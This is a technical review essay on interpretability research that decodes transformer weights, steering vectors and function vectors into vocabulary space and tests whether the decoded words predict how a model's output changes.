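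The paper also reports the average overlap for all neurons, measured as the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across the two lists. Keys overlapped more with their own values than with other values from the same layer, but the average was at most about 0.08 in any layer, or some 15 shared tokens out of 100. For the paired vectors of W_Q and W_K, it was at most about 0.02, or four shared tokens. With overlap this low, agreement between the two lists can support the method for only a small share of neurons. Low overlap doesn't necessarily count against the method, though, since a neuron that responds to "France" might well promote "Paris".

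### Do active weights decode to the same words as hidden states?

In the next experiment, Dar and colleagues ran GPT-2 medium on 60 film reviews from the IMDB website. At each layer and token position, they took the top 100 tokens of the hidden state h and the top 100 of each of the m most active weight vectors x_1, …, x_m of one type. They then computed the share of the hidden state's tokens that appeared in at least one of the other lists:

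R_k = | top_k(h) ∩ ( top_k(x_1) ∪ … ∪ top_k(x_m) ) | / k, with k = 100

The overlap was greater than with a randomly chosen hidden state, but still modest. Even in the best layer, it averaged about 0.30 for feed-forward values, 0.25 for vectors from W_O, 0.20 for vectors from W_V and 0.14 for keys. Dar et al. conclude that the active weights mirror the hidden states "at least to some extent". Comparing the weights with the hidden state after the last layer gave a similar result.

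Some of this overlap would appear even if the words played no role in the model's computation. A key is most active when it points in a similar direction to the block's input, and any fixed matrix gives similar scores to vectors that point in similar directions. The layer has just added the most active values and W_O vectors to the hidden state they are compared with, so they are part of it. Repeating the measurement with a random matrix in place of E would show how much of the overlap depends on the vocabulary. Dar and colleagues compared only with random hidden states, which doesn't show whether the overlap comes from the vocabulary or from these similarities between the vectors.

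### What fine-tuning changed

The researchers trained a small 12-layer GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, to see whether decoding could reveal what the model had learned. They replaced its output step with a classifier and trained the last three layers. Then they subtracted the old weights from the new ones and decoded the differences.

In a random sample, the differences often decoded to words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence", sometimes only after reversing the sign. This happened for W_Q, W_K, W_V and the feed-forward keys, which read from the residual stream, but not for W_O or the feed-forward values, which write to it. Dar and colleagues call this curious but don't explain it.

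Gradient descent may explain this. It changes a weight vector that reads from the stream by adding or subtracting multiples of the hidden states the vector has read, and hidden states from film reviews are likely to decode to words about films. It changes a vector that writes to the stream by multiples of an error signal from the classifier. Nothing ties that signal to the vocabulary, because the classifier has replaced the unembedding matrix. If this explanation is right, the sentiment words partly reflect the reviews that the model was trained on.

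A steering vector also writes to the residual stream, so this experiment doesn't support decoding steering vectors. But it is only weak evidence against decoding them, because the fine-tuned model no longer predicted words.

### Comparing and joining models

Two models trained from different random starting points represent the same information in different coordinates. If they share a vocabulary, multiplying each model's weights by its own embedding matrix converts both sets of weights into scores over the same tokens. Dar and colleagues tried this on pairs from 25 copies of BERT, an older Google language model, that differ only in their random seeds. They correlated the decoded weight vectors of one copy with those of the other, averaged the absolute correlations for each pair of layers, and used an algorithm to find the best one-to-one matching of layers.

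For every type of weight, decoded layers mostly matched the layer with the same number in the other copy, while the matching looked random without decoding. The result doesn't rely on hand-picked examples, and it holds even though BERT has a nonlinear output step that the derivation doesn't cover. It shows that a layer's weights relate to the token embeddings in a similar way from one training run to the next. But researchers could match layers this way using any shared set of reference points, whether or not the models compute with words.

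The last experiment, called stitching, comes closest to an intervention. The researchers took hidden states from GPT-2 medium, converted them into scores over the vocabulary, and converted the scores into hidden states for the smaller GPT-2:

h_B = h_A · E_A · E_B⁺

Here E_A and E_B are the two models' embedding matrices, and E_B⁺ is a pseudo-inverse of E_B. Dar et al. fed the converted hidden states to the three layers they had trained on film reviews. If the scores carried the relevant information, those layers should still be able to classify the reviews.

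When the combined model took its hidden states from the top layers of GPT-2 medium, it reached about 70% accuracy with 3 of 11 random seeds. The other eight seeds did not do significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. In the explainer, Dar admits that the method didn't work as smoothly as expected. The three successes show that hidden states can sometimes remain useful after being converted into vocabulary scores, but not that the top words are enough, since stitching keeps the scores of all 50,257 tokens and uses the pseudo-inverse that the researchers rejected for producing word lists.

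### Later tests of decoded weights

Most of this evidence is correlational, and the word lists rely on selection. Elhelo and Geva later tested the W_VO tables more rigorously, on 20 relations in six models. For the relation between a country and its capital, for example, they scored each head by how often the correct capital was among the top entries in the country's row of the head's table. For models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, they used the embedding matrix for the input side of the table and the unembedding matrix for the output side, as Elhage and colleagues had suggested.

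They then ran the models on short prompts such as "This is a document about England" and decoded each head's output. In Llama-3.1 8B, the scores from the weights had correlations of 0.71 to 0.95 with the scores from these outputs for most relations, but only 0.46 for matching companies to products. Surrounding text could also weaken the correlation. For mapping a word to its last letter, it fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the head could attend to the rest of the prompt.

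Both scores come from decoding, so the correlations show that the weights predict which words a head writes, but not whether the model's output depends on those words. To test that, Elhelo and Geva switched off the heads with the highest scores for a relation. For capitals, accuracy fell from 97% to 0%, while accuracy on other tasks did not fall. When they switched off random heads instead, accuracy on capitals was 95%. The effect was less specific for comparatives such as "bigger", where accuracy fell from 91% to 20% but accuracy on other tasks also fell, from 92% to 63%. These experiments provide the causal evidence that Dar et al.'s paper lacks, at least for W_VO and for relations between single tokens.

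Decoding feed-forward neurons has been less successful. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva tested whether decoded input weights predict what activates a neuron in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026). They turned the decoded tokens into descriptions, had a language model write texts that fit or didn't fit each description, and checked whether the neuron responded more strongly to the fitting texts. In Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, descriptions made by repeatedly taking the top tokens of a neuron's weights did no better than chance.

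The researchers attribute the difficulty to neurons that mix several concepts. Their method, ROTATE, looks for directions close to the neuron's weights whose scores are concentrated on a few tokens, and decodes those instead. Between 46% and 71% of the resulting descriptions passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 17–25% for a random baseline. The descriptions also drew on example texts, so the pass rates don't reflect the decoded words alone. Still, the results suggest that feed-forward weights contain information about words that a single list of top tokens misses.

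### Did Dar and colleagues explain computation by adding word vectors?

Todd and colleagues present their function vectors as a challenge to this line of work. They read Dar and colleagues as suggesting that many of a transformer's calculations amount to word-vector arithmetic, in which adding a fixed offset to one word's vector gives the vector of a related word. For example, one offset might turn "France" into "Paris" and "Italy" into "Rome". On that view, a function vector would be just another such offset.

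Dar et al. argue that adding a fixed vector v to word embeddings could not produce antonyms. If v turned "big" into "small", it would also have to turn "small" into "big". Adding v twice would then leave the embedding unchanged, which is possible only if v is zero. But their antonym vector works in both directions, so it must do something other than shift one word's embedding to another's.

This argument against fixed offsets is sound, but it applies to only part of what Dar and colleagues proposed. Their account of feed-forward values resembles an offset, since a value vector adds the same scores each time, multiplied by the neuron's activation. They also describe a hidden state as roughly a weighted sum of vectors that each stand for a concept. But they call an attention head's decoded W_VO a transition matrix, and a matrix can give each input its own output. If "big" is (1, 0) and "small"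 is (0, 1), a matrix that swaps the two coordinates turns each word into the other, whereas adding (−1, 1) turns "big" into "small" but turns "small" into (−1, 2) instead of "big". Elhelo and Geva found heads whose decoded tables map words to their antonyms, and in Llama-3.1 8B the tables' antonym scores correlated at 0.90 with the heads' actual output.

Dar and colleagues did not claim that a vector's decoded words account for everything it does. They take the view that transformers operate "implicitly in the embedding space", but describe this as pushing their perspective to the extreme. In the latest version of the paper, they conclude that researchers can understand transformers this way "at least in part", and acknowledge in the limitations section that factors other than vocabulary may be involved. In the published abstract, they say only that the findings "open the door" to such methods.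 Their framework also allows an added vector to have indirect effects, because later keys and heads can respond to it.

Dar et al. and Todd et al. disagree about how much a vector's top words reveal. Whenever E has a right inverse, a vector's complete list of word scores determines the vector, so any vector can be represented as a list of scored words, even if a person would find the list meaningless. The framework is useful for interpretation only if a short list of top words captures most of what later layers respond to. Dar et al. did not test this for a vector added to a running model. Todd et al. did, by trying to rebuild function vectors from their decoded words.

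## When do the decoded words predict what an added vector does?

The best evidence for reading vectors as words comes from interventions in a model's later layers. Several groups have used decoded words to choose a vector to add, or to predict whether adding it would work, and the output often changed as the words suggested.

### Choosing neurons by their words

After their annotation study, Geva and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 less toxic. They searched the decoded tokens of its value vectors for words such as "safe" and "thank", and in under five minutes found ten vectors whose top tokens formed coherent, positive groups. One decodes to "peaceful", "stable", "healthy" and "calm", and another to variants of "thank". All ten come from layers 14 to 23 of the 24-layer model. To activate them, the researchers set each vector's coefficient to 3, a high value.

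Their reasoning relies on the direct effect. Leaving normalisation aside, if e_w is token w's row of the unembedding matrix, adding a value vector v with coefficient m rescales the token's probability:

p(w | h + m·v) ∝ exp(e_w · h) · exp(m · e_w · v)

With m = 3, the probability of a token with a score of 1 under v, relative to that of a token with a score of 0, is multiplied by e³, or about 20.

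The test used 1,225 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. An automated classifier rated 58.5% of GPT-2's ordinary continuations as toxic. That fell to 30.8% with the ten neurons switched on, compared with 46.9% when a list of offensive words was banned instead. Switching on the neurons also made the model somewhat worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity (lower is better) from 21.7 to 25.3.

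As a comparison, Geva and colleagues switched on ten random vectors whose top tokens the classifier had rated harmless. Toxicity fell only to 52.7%, so the choice of words mattered. But they didn't measure whether GPT-2 wrote the decoded words, such as "thank" and "peaceful", more often. Vectors with coherent but unrelated words, such as names of drinks, would have made a stricter comparison.

### A fixed update that finds capital cities

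In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) took a vector from one prompt and used it on others. They gave GPT-2 medium the capital of Somalia as an example and asked for the capital of Poland. The logit lens showed "Poland" as the top token in layers 15 to 18, then "Warsaw" from layer 19 on, once that layer's feed-forward block had added its output.

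The researchers saved that output vector and used it to replace the outputs of the last six feed-forward blocks on unrelated prompts. Each prompt repeated a meaningless string such as "table mug free China", so the model would normally continue with "China". With the saved vector, it predicted "Beijing". Across the countries tested, the correct capital rose on average from about tenth place to about third in the model's predictions, and came first 21.3% of the time. A vector saved from a prompt about capital letters put the right word first 53.5% of the time, and one saved from a prompt about the past tense did so 7.8% of the time.

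It may seem odd that one fixed vector can produce both "Warsaw" and "Beijing", since its direct effect on the scores is the same for every prompt. But the hidden state can supply the rest. Suppose that the vector raises every capital by 4 and lowers every country by 3:

| Token | Score before, "China" prompt | Vector's score | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10 | −3 | 7 |
| Beijing | 6 | +4 | 10 |
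| Poland | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Warsaw | 1 | +4 | 5 |

On a prompt that repeats "Poland", Warsaw would start well ahead of Beijing, and adding the same vector would move Warsaw to first place. Such a vector would decode to a list of capitals, and anyone who knew that list and the hidden state's own scores could predict the answer. The correct capital ranks about tenth before the vector is added, which fits this account.

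The account is still an inference, because Merullo and colleagues decoded the hidden states before and after the update, not the update itself. Their set-up also favours a direct effect, because they replaced all the later feed-forward blocks, so only attention heads could still respond to the vector.

The vector also had no real effect for 37% of countries. In GPT-J, it worked well for capital letters but only weakly for capital cities and past tenses. The logit lens showed the switch from question word to answer mainly in one-to-one relations, and not when the model had to name a country's official language, which several countries may share. Still, the vector helped with ordinary zero-shot questions about capital cities. GPT-2 medium often answers these by starting a full sentence, and inserting the vector raised the share of immediate correct answers from 5.6% to 33.0%.

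### Clear words, no effect

Geva et al. and Merullo et al. picked a few promising vectors. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) instead sampled vectors at random from every layer of two Gemma 2 models to see how often decoded words predict an effect. The vectors came from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers call the dictionary's entries features and can steer a model by amplifying one.

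For each feature, Arad and colleagues took the top 20 decoded tokens. They then strongly amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and checked whether any of those tokens became likely:

output score = P(after) − P(before), where P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) · probability

The rank and probability are those of the highest-ranked decoded token. A score near 1 means the model is almost certain to write one of the feature's decoded words next.

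The scores were close to zero in the first half of the network and rose in the last third. About 60% of all features scored below 0.01, so most did almost nothing to promote the words they decoded to.

Some of the failures decode to very clean lists, so you can't always tell from a list whether adding the vector will work. A feature in layer 11 of the smaller model decodes to "engineers", "engineer" and "engineering", but has an output score of zero. Features for "machines" and "exposure" also did nothing. But a feature in layer 22 that decodes to forms of "hair" produced "her hair a mess".

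Other features had an effect that their top words describe only indirectly. A feature in layer 8 decodes to "primary", but at high strength it made the model write "school" repeatedly. A feature in layer 18 has "contact" as its top token and produced "lenses", which is further down its list. In both cases the model wrote what usually follows the decoded word. The later layers seem to have responded to the added vector as if that word had just appeared, and predicted the next one.

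The output score is useful for choosing features. Arad and colleagues counted how often a feature's decoded tokens appeared in 20-token continuations. They appeared an average of 0.5 to 0.6 times per text for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 times for features with an output score above 0.9. In later layers alone, the average for all features was about 0.8, and the gap was similar.

Arad and colleagues also report a two- to threefold improvement on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, but part of this comes from their rerun of the benchmark. At layer 20 of the larger model, the benchmark's creators had reported a score of 0.191 for autoencoder features. The rerun gave 0.293 without feature selection and 0.546 with it. At layer 31, the corresponding scores were 0.140, 0.387 and 0.470, so selection raised the score there by only about a fifth. Computing an output score also requires an intervention,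 so these results don't show that decoding alone can pick good features.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared decoded and promoted tokens more directly. A language model turned each list of tokens into a short description of the feature. The same model then had to choose which of three sets of texts matched the description. One set was generated while amplifying that feature, and the other two while amplifying other features.

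For features from Gemma 2's residual stream, the judge chose correctly 56.5% of the time with descriptions from decoded tokens and 54.9% with descriptions from promoted tokens, a difference within the margin of error. Descriptions of the inputs that activate the feature did worse, at 49.2%, and guessing would give 33%. Decoding a feature was therefore about as informative as running the model, but neither was very informative. The judge would score about 56.5% if the description settled roughly a third of the cases and the judge guessed the rest. As in Arad and colleagues' experiments, decoding improved with layer depth.

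### Predicting where steering works

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, the independent researcher Jayadev Billa looked for a way to predict an intervention's effect without running it. The proposed measure, A_lin, is the accuracy of the logit lens at a given layer:

A_lin(ℓ) = share of prompts whose correct answer has the highest score in W_U · LN(h_ℓ)

To steer, Billa chose one answer as the target and took the difference between two averages:

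d_ℓ = mean h_ℓ over prompts with the target answer − mean h_ℓ over the other prompts

Billa added this vector to the prompts with other answers and measured how much the target's probability rose.

The main experiment used 25 concept families, 24 of which gave usable results. Each family has two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "solid" and "liquid", with balanced groups of prompts built from consistent templates. In five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, a family's highest A_lin across layers had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. A_lin in Gemma 2 2B also predicted steering in Llama-3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.88.

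Billa also decoded the steering vectors themselves. In the three models tested, a vector's decoded score for its target word correlated at 0.73 to 0.84 with the effect of adding the vector on that word's probability. This is the most direct support so far for the vocabulary reading, because it compares decoding and steering on the same word, across many concepts that Billa did not choose for their clean word lists.

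In a separate set of five broader families, including arithmetic and geography, the effect depended on the layer. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the logit lens never gave the right answer in layers 0 to 15, and steering there did nothing. Both began to work in roughly the last third of the network. Billa also steered prompts about London towards "Paris". At layer 22, this made "Big Ben is located in" continue with "the heart of Paris, France", but at layer 13 it didn't change the continuation.

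Information about the answer was present much earlier. A probe, a classifier trained on the hidden states, could tell target prompts from the others with over 93% accuracy at every layer. But for sequences such as the months of the year, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.4 percentage points, compared with 35 at the best layer for steering. Each hidden state has 2,304 numbers, so a probe can separate almost any two groups, and its accuracy is weak evidence that the model would respond to the vector.

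### Why late answer directions decode to the answer

These results are much less surprising once you work out what the vectors contain. At the last layer L, leaving normalisation aside, the decoded scores of a mean-difference vector are

W_U · d_L = average logits on target prompts − average logits on the other prompts

If the model usually answers correctly, "Asia" has a higher logit on prompts whose answer is Asia than on prompts whose answer is Europe, so the vector must give "Asia" a positive score. The way Billa built the vector makes it an answer direction.

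A vector v added after the last layer has only its direct effect, W_U · v, because no later layers can act on it. If v is added a few layers earlier, the remaining layers can act on it, but there are few of them. The decoded words should therefore predict the effect of adding v well near the output and less well further back.

A_lin depends on the same scores. When the logit lens reads the right answers at some layer, it must score the target highly on target prompts and something else higher on other prompts. The difference between the average vectors for the two groups of prompts will then usually decode to the target. A correlation between A_lin and steering in late layers mostly confirms that the direct effect follows the formula.

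Billa checked whether depth alone could explain the link, since both A_lin and the steering effect rise towards the output. Across the layers of Gemma 2 2B and the five broader families, the rank correlation was 0.78. After controlling for depth, the correlation was 0.51 overall and a statistically non-significant 0.37 for geography alone. So A_lin carries some information beyond depth. But always steering at the second-to-last layer achieved 79–100% of the best possible effect, depending on the family. Choosing the layer with the highest A_lin, excluding the last layer, achieved nearly 100%.

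### What else the correlation reflects

Billa acknowledges a floor effect in the correlation across concept families. In Gemma 2 2B, about half of the families had a peak A_lin below 0.1, and steering raised the target's probability by at most 2.4 percentage points in these families. Such a cluster of near-zero pairs produces a high correlation even if A_lin and the effect of steering are unrelated among the other families. Among families above 0.1, the correlation fell to 0.52 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.50 in Pythia 2.8B, but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Billa links the difference to model size, though the highest value came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest of the five.

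The floor may also arise because the model rarely answers some families' questions with the expected word. At the last layer, the logit lens is the same as the model's output step, so a family with a peak A_lin near zero is probably one of these. Prompts that don't lead the model to say "ancient" or "modern" won't produce a good "modern" vector. Using the model's own accuracy as the predictor would show how much the logit lens adds.

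A_lin has another weakness in families with two answers. If the lens showed "even" for every prompt about odd and even numbers, it would be right half the time, but the difference between the two groups might contain nothing about the answer. In Gemma 2 2B, no controlled family had a peak A_lin above 0.5. The "plant" and "animal" family had one of the highest peaks, 0.49, but steering added only 3.8 percentage points.

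The result also depends on the matched design. Across the broader families, which differ in prompt format and number of possible answers, the correlation between A_lin and steerability was 0.18 and not significant. Billa argues that these differences hid the relationship. This is plausible, since a rise in probability means something different with two possible answers than with dozens. But people steering a model seldom have a matched set of concepts.

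Billa gives details of the steering vectors for a selection of families in Gemma 2 2B, chosen to span the full range of results. These are the eight controlled ones:

| Answers | Peak A_lin | Target's rank among decoded tokens | Vector length | Rise in target's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe / Asia | 0.41 | 3 | 112.5 | 0.198 |
| metal / wood | 0.38 | 1 | 132.8 | 0.167 |
| solid / liquid | 0.21 | 1 | 117.2 | 0.146 |
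| mammal / bird | 0.42 | 8 | 57.8 | 0.132 |
| day / night | 0.13 | 1 | 97.1 | 0.064 |
| singular / plural | 0.14 | 1 | 38.4 | 0.050 |
| even / odd | 0.27 | 15,198 | 13.9 | 0.006 |
| natural / artificial | 0.00 | 220,916 | 2.4 | 0.000 |

Billa treats the odd-and-even family as an exception because steering fails even though its A_lin is moderate. It is an exception only for A_lin. The decoded words predict the failure, since decoding the vector ranks thousands of other tokens above "odd".

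The other exception is gender, with the answers "he" and "she". In the discussion, Billa reports a steering effect of only 1.2 percentage points and explains that "she" already had a probability of about 0.4, which left little room for improvement. This explanation is weak, because a token at 0.4 is unusually easy to move. Raising its logit by one takes its probability from 0.40 to 0.64, while the same increase takes a token at 0.01 only to 0.027. However, the paper's list of all the families gives the effect as 15.1 points, which would make gender an ordinary success.

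The table also shows that a ranked word list doesn't indicate how large a vector's effect will be. In four families the target is the top decoded token, but the effects range from 5 to nearly 17 percentage points. The vector's length accounts for much of the variation, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the effect across these eight families. Billa's decoded scores don't reflect length because they apply the final normalisation to the vector itself, so vectors that point the same way get the same scores. In the model, the normalisation applies to the whole hidden state, so a longer vector has a larger effect. This may be one reason A_lin, which is computed without the steering vector, predicted steering better than the vector's own decoded score did.

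### Removing the part that decodes to the answer

If late steering works by raising the answer's score, removing the part of the vector that raises the score should stop the steering from working. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on vectors much like Billa's in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. Their models read a request and a list of software tools, then wrote the name of the tool to use. To switch a model from one tool to another, they took the average hidden state for requests that need the second tool and subtracted the average for requests that need the first. They then added a scaled copy of the difference at the last token of the prompt.

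Adding the vector at the last layer made eight models write the chosen tool's name in 56–78% of 210 pairings. The failures were what we would expect if the vector acted directly on the next token. Steering never worked between the four tools whose names began with "get", such as get_weather and get_news, because the vector could only promote "get" as the next token, which the model was going to write anyway. The model then finished the original tool's name.

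The researchers next removed the part of each vector that lay along the output weights for the tool names, then rescaled the rest to the vector's original length. After this change, steering at the last layer worked for at most 2 of the 210 pairs in each of the three models tested. But in the middle layers where steering had most outperformed a vector built only from the output weights, 92–100% of the successful switches remained, even when the researchers removed the parts for all fifteen tools.

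So even a vector that points from one answer to another can work when the answer can't be decoded from it, if the model has enough layers left to process it. Billa's middle-layer vectors had no such effect, perhaps because of the task. Wu and colleagues list the tool names in the prompt, and in one model they found that attention from the last token to those names increases late in the network. A vector added earlier could therefore influence which name the later layers copy. Function vectors must also depend on later processing, since they lose their effect when added in late layers. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports many cases where they work even though the answer can't be decoded with the logit lens at any layer.

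## Can a function vector be rebuilt from the words it decodes to?

If the decoded words explain what a vector does, we should be able to use those words alone to make another vector that does the same thing. Todd and colleagues tried this with function vectors from GPT-J. They decoded each vector, used an optimiser to search for a new vector that decodes to the same words, and added the new vector to the model in place of the original.

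### How to extract a function vector

The extraction starts from prompts that give ten worked examples of a task and then a new query. Each example has its input on a line marked "Q:" and its output on a line marked "A:". For each task, Todd and colleagues took 100 prompts that GPT-J answers correctly and averaged the output of every attention head at the last token:

ā_ℓj(t) = (1/100) · Σ_p a_ℓj(p)

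Here a_ℓj(p) is what head j in layer ℓ adds to the residual stream on prompt p, and the sum runs over the prompts for task t. Averaging removes most of what depends on the individual query and keeps what the prompts share, including the question-and-answer format as well as the task.

GPT-J has 448 attention heads, and most of them contribute little to tasks of this kind. To find the ones that matter, the researchers shuffled the outputs among the examples, so that the pairs no longer followed a rule. They ran GPT-J on a shuffled prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer y rose:

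effect of head j in layer ℓ = p(y, with the head's output replaced) − p(y, without)

They averaged this effect over 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks and ranked the heads. No single head does much, and even the best one raises the correct answer's probability by only about five percentage points. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the top ten:

v_t = Σ ā_ℓj(t), over the ten highest-ranked heads

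Function vectors for all tasks are built from the same ten heads, so two vectors differ only in these heads' average outputs. The researchers stopped at ten because adding more heads brought little improvement on most tasks. On prompts with examples, the ten heads attend mainly to the example outputs. Three of them also behave like induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed the current token the last time it appeared.

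Most of the ten heads are in the early and middle layers, but one is in layer 24. Todd and colleagues add the whole sum at one layer, usually layer 9, reasoning that nearby layers of a transformer share a common set of coordinates. The representational drift that Belrose and colleagues measured suggests that this is only roughly true, particularly for layers so far apart. As a check, Todd and colleagues also tried adding each head's average at its own layer. This worked about as well overall, although it was worse for translation into French and better for past tenses. Pham, Segeler and colleagues later studied function vectors for instructions in *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (2026) and got higher accuracy by distributing the vector this way.

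A function vector depends heavily on the prompt format. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) reports that function vectors for the same concept are nearly at right angles if one comes from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. A function vector is therefore one of several vectors that can make a model do a task, and the words it decodes to may reflect the format as well as the task.

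### How well the vectors work

Todd and colleagues report their main results for six tasks: giving antonyms, capitalising words, naming countries' capitals, translating from English to French, and forming past tenses and plurals. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was the model's top prediction. They tested only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so 100% would mean the vector fully replaces the examples. Dropping this restriction hardly changed the results.

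| Model | Vector added | Shuffled examples | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | none | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J | average hidden state | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J | function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | none | 32.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | function vector | 90.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | none | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

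On 34 further tasks, the zero-shot average with a function vector was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2.

The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. One prompt describes finding the word "knight" in a book and looking it up in a dictionary. With the English-French vector added, GPT-J gave the meaning as "chevalier" and then continued in French. When the antonym vector was added, GPT-J completed five such sentences with the right antonym 46–68% of the time, compared with less than 3% without it.

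### What the vectors decode to

To decode a function vector, Todd and colleagues treated it as if it were a final hidden state and applied the model's whole output step, including normalisation and softmax. These are the top five tokens for each of the six tasks:

| Task | Decoded tokens |
|---|---|
| Plurals | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones |
| Past tenses | received, changed, killed, answered, Changed |
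| Capitals | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid |
| Antonyms | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy |
| Capitalising | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter, Actor, Container |
| English to French | "masc", "embr" and three symbols or fragments of characters |

For most tasks, the tokens that the function vector decodes to are possible answers. For example, the vector for matching products to companies decodes to Microsoft, Motorola, Samsung, Disney and IBM. The words from the antonym vector suggest reversal, so they describe the task instead.

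The French vector's tokens look like nonsense, and the German and Spanish vectors decode to similar lists. The three lists share three of their top five tokens, so a reader could hardly tell from them which vector translates into which language. GPT-J still translates into French when given the French vector.

Conversely, two vectors with some of the clearest word lists in the paper had little effect on GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy. The vector for matching athletes to sports decodes to "basketball", "football", "soccer", "baseball" and "tennis", and the one for classifying film reviews decodes to "positive", "negative" and "neutral". Accuracy counts only the top prediction, so it may miss smaller changes. Even so, the two vectors resemble the autoencoder features that had clean word lists but no effect.

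### The rebuilding test

A meaningful list might still contain everything that the model needs. To test this, Todd and colleagues tried to rebuild each vector from its decoded distribution. Write D(v) for the probabilities that the output step gives for a vector v, and Q for the target distribution. The optimiser looks for the vector that minimises the cross-entropy between them:

v̂ = the v that minimises −Σ_w Q(w) · log D(v)(w)

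The cross-entropy is lowest when D(v) equals Q. The researchers used two targets for each task. The first was the function vector's full decoded distribution over about 50,000 tokens. The second kept only the 100 most probable tokens and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one. The optimiser matched both targets closely, with KL divergences of at most 0.0145 for the full distribution and 0.0052 for the top 100 tokens.

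They then added the rebuilt vectors to GPT-J on zero-shot prompts. The ± figures are standard deviations over random seeds, and the last row gives simple means over the six tasks.

| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2 ± 2.0% | 4.8 ± 2.0% | 39.6 ± 2.6% |
| Capitalising | 70.5 ± 2.4% | 5.7 ± 2.2% | 51.5 ± 11.6% |
| Capitals | 83.2 ± 2.7% | 58.1 ± 18.5% | 29.0 ± 15.1% |
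| English to French | 44.7 ± 1.2% | 4.8 ± 1.7% | 42.0 ± 5.6% |
| Past tenses | 19.7 ± 5.9% | 4.4 ± 1.4% | 6.8 ± 2.6% |
| Plurals | 47.0 ± 3.4% | 23.3 ± 6.1% | 27.4 ± 4.7% |
| Average | 52.2% | 16.9% | 32.7% |

Without a vector, GPT-J averages 5.5% on these tasks. The vectors rebuilt from 100 tokens keep about a quarter of the original vectors' improvement over that baseline, and those rebuilt from all tokens keep nearly 60%. On four of the six tasks, the 100-token vectors score between 4% and 6%, so they probably do nothing useful there.

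Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector contains necessary information beyond its top decoded words. The four failures support this well. They also make the stronger claim that function vectors "cannot be reduced to a probability vector over a set of words". The all-token column is more relevant to that claim, but it is harder to interpret.

In that column, the French vector rebuilt from the full distribution reaches 42.0% accuracy, compared with 44.7% for the original. The difference is well within the error bars, even though the top of the decoded list is nonsense. The scores contain nearly everything GPT-J needs to translate into French, but not in a form that a person can read.

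### Why the top 100 tokens did better for capitals

Capitals are the only task where the vector rebuilt from 100 tokens did better than the one rebuilt from all tokens (58% against 29%). This is odd, since the full distribution contains everything in the 100-token one.

The difference could partly be due to chance. Both standard deviations are above 15 percentage points, and the ranges overlap. The paper's experiments usually use five seeds. If this one did too, and the runs are independent, the difference is about 2.7 times its standard error. That would be fairly unlikely to happen by chance in a single comparison, but this is the most surprising of six comparisons, and five runs is a small sample.

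If the difference is real, the way the researchers shortened the distribution may explain it. They kept 100 tokens and set all the others to zero, so the optimisation favours a vector that pushes the others' scores down. For capitals, the KL divergence of 0.0002 means that the rebuilt vector gives at least 99.98% of its decoded probability to the 100 chosen tokens. If most of these are capitals, the rebuilt vector favours capitals more strongly than the original does.

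Such a vector could work as suggested for Merullo and colleagues' update, where the added vector favours capitals in general and the hidden state determines which one. It might also work more simply, since the dataset contains 197 countries and 100 tokens could begin the names of about half their capitals. It would help to know whether the rebuilt vector does better on capitals whose first tokens are among its 100 than on the others.

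Plurals are the other task where 100 tokens recover a substantial part of the effect, and their list also consists of possible answers. Past tense is an exception, because its list is just as clear but the rebuilt vector fails. However, the original past-tense vector reaches only 19.7%, so there is little effect to recover.

### How much of a vector fits in a list of scores?

A hidden state in GPT-J has 4,096 numbers. Matching the probabilities of 100 tokens fixes only 99 quantities, because the probabilities must add up to one. The other tokens only have to score low, which rules out some vectors but leaves more than one. The optimiser's starting point and method determine which of those it finds.

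Any other summary of a vector in 99 numbers would leave about as much of it undetermined. Todd and colleagues did not compare the top tokens with such a summary, such as the function vector's components along 99 random directions. Those components would capture on average about 2.4% of the vector's squared length. If a vector rebuilt from them did not improve accuracy on the capitals task, then the 58% accuracy from 100 tokens would suggest that words describe the function vector unusually efficiently.

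The complete list of scores, however, usually determines the whole vector. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses this to recover hidden states from a model's output. If a hidden state has *n* numbers, the log probabilities of about *n* tokens are enough to recover it, up to multiplication by a fixed matrix. For GPT-J, that would be about 4,100 of the 50,000 tokens.

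Softmax loses very little of this information, because the only direction it can remove is the one that raises every token's score by the same amount.

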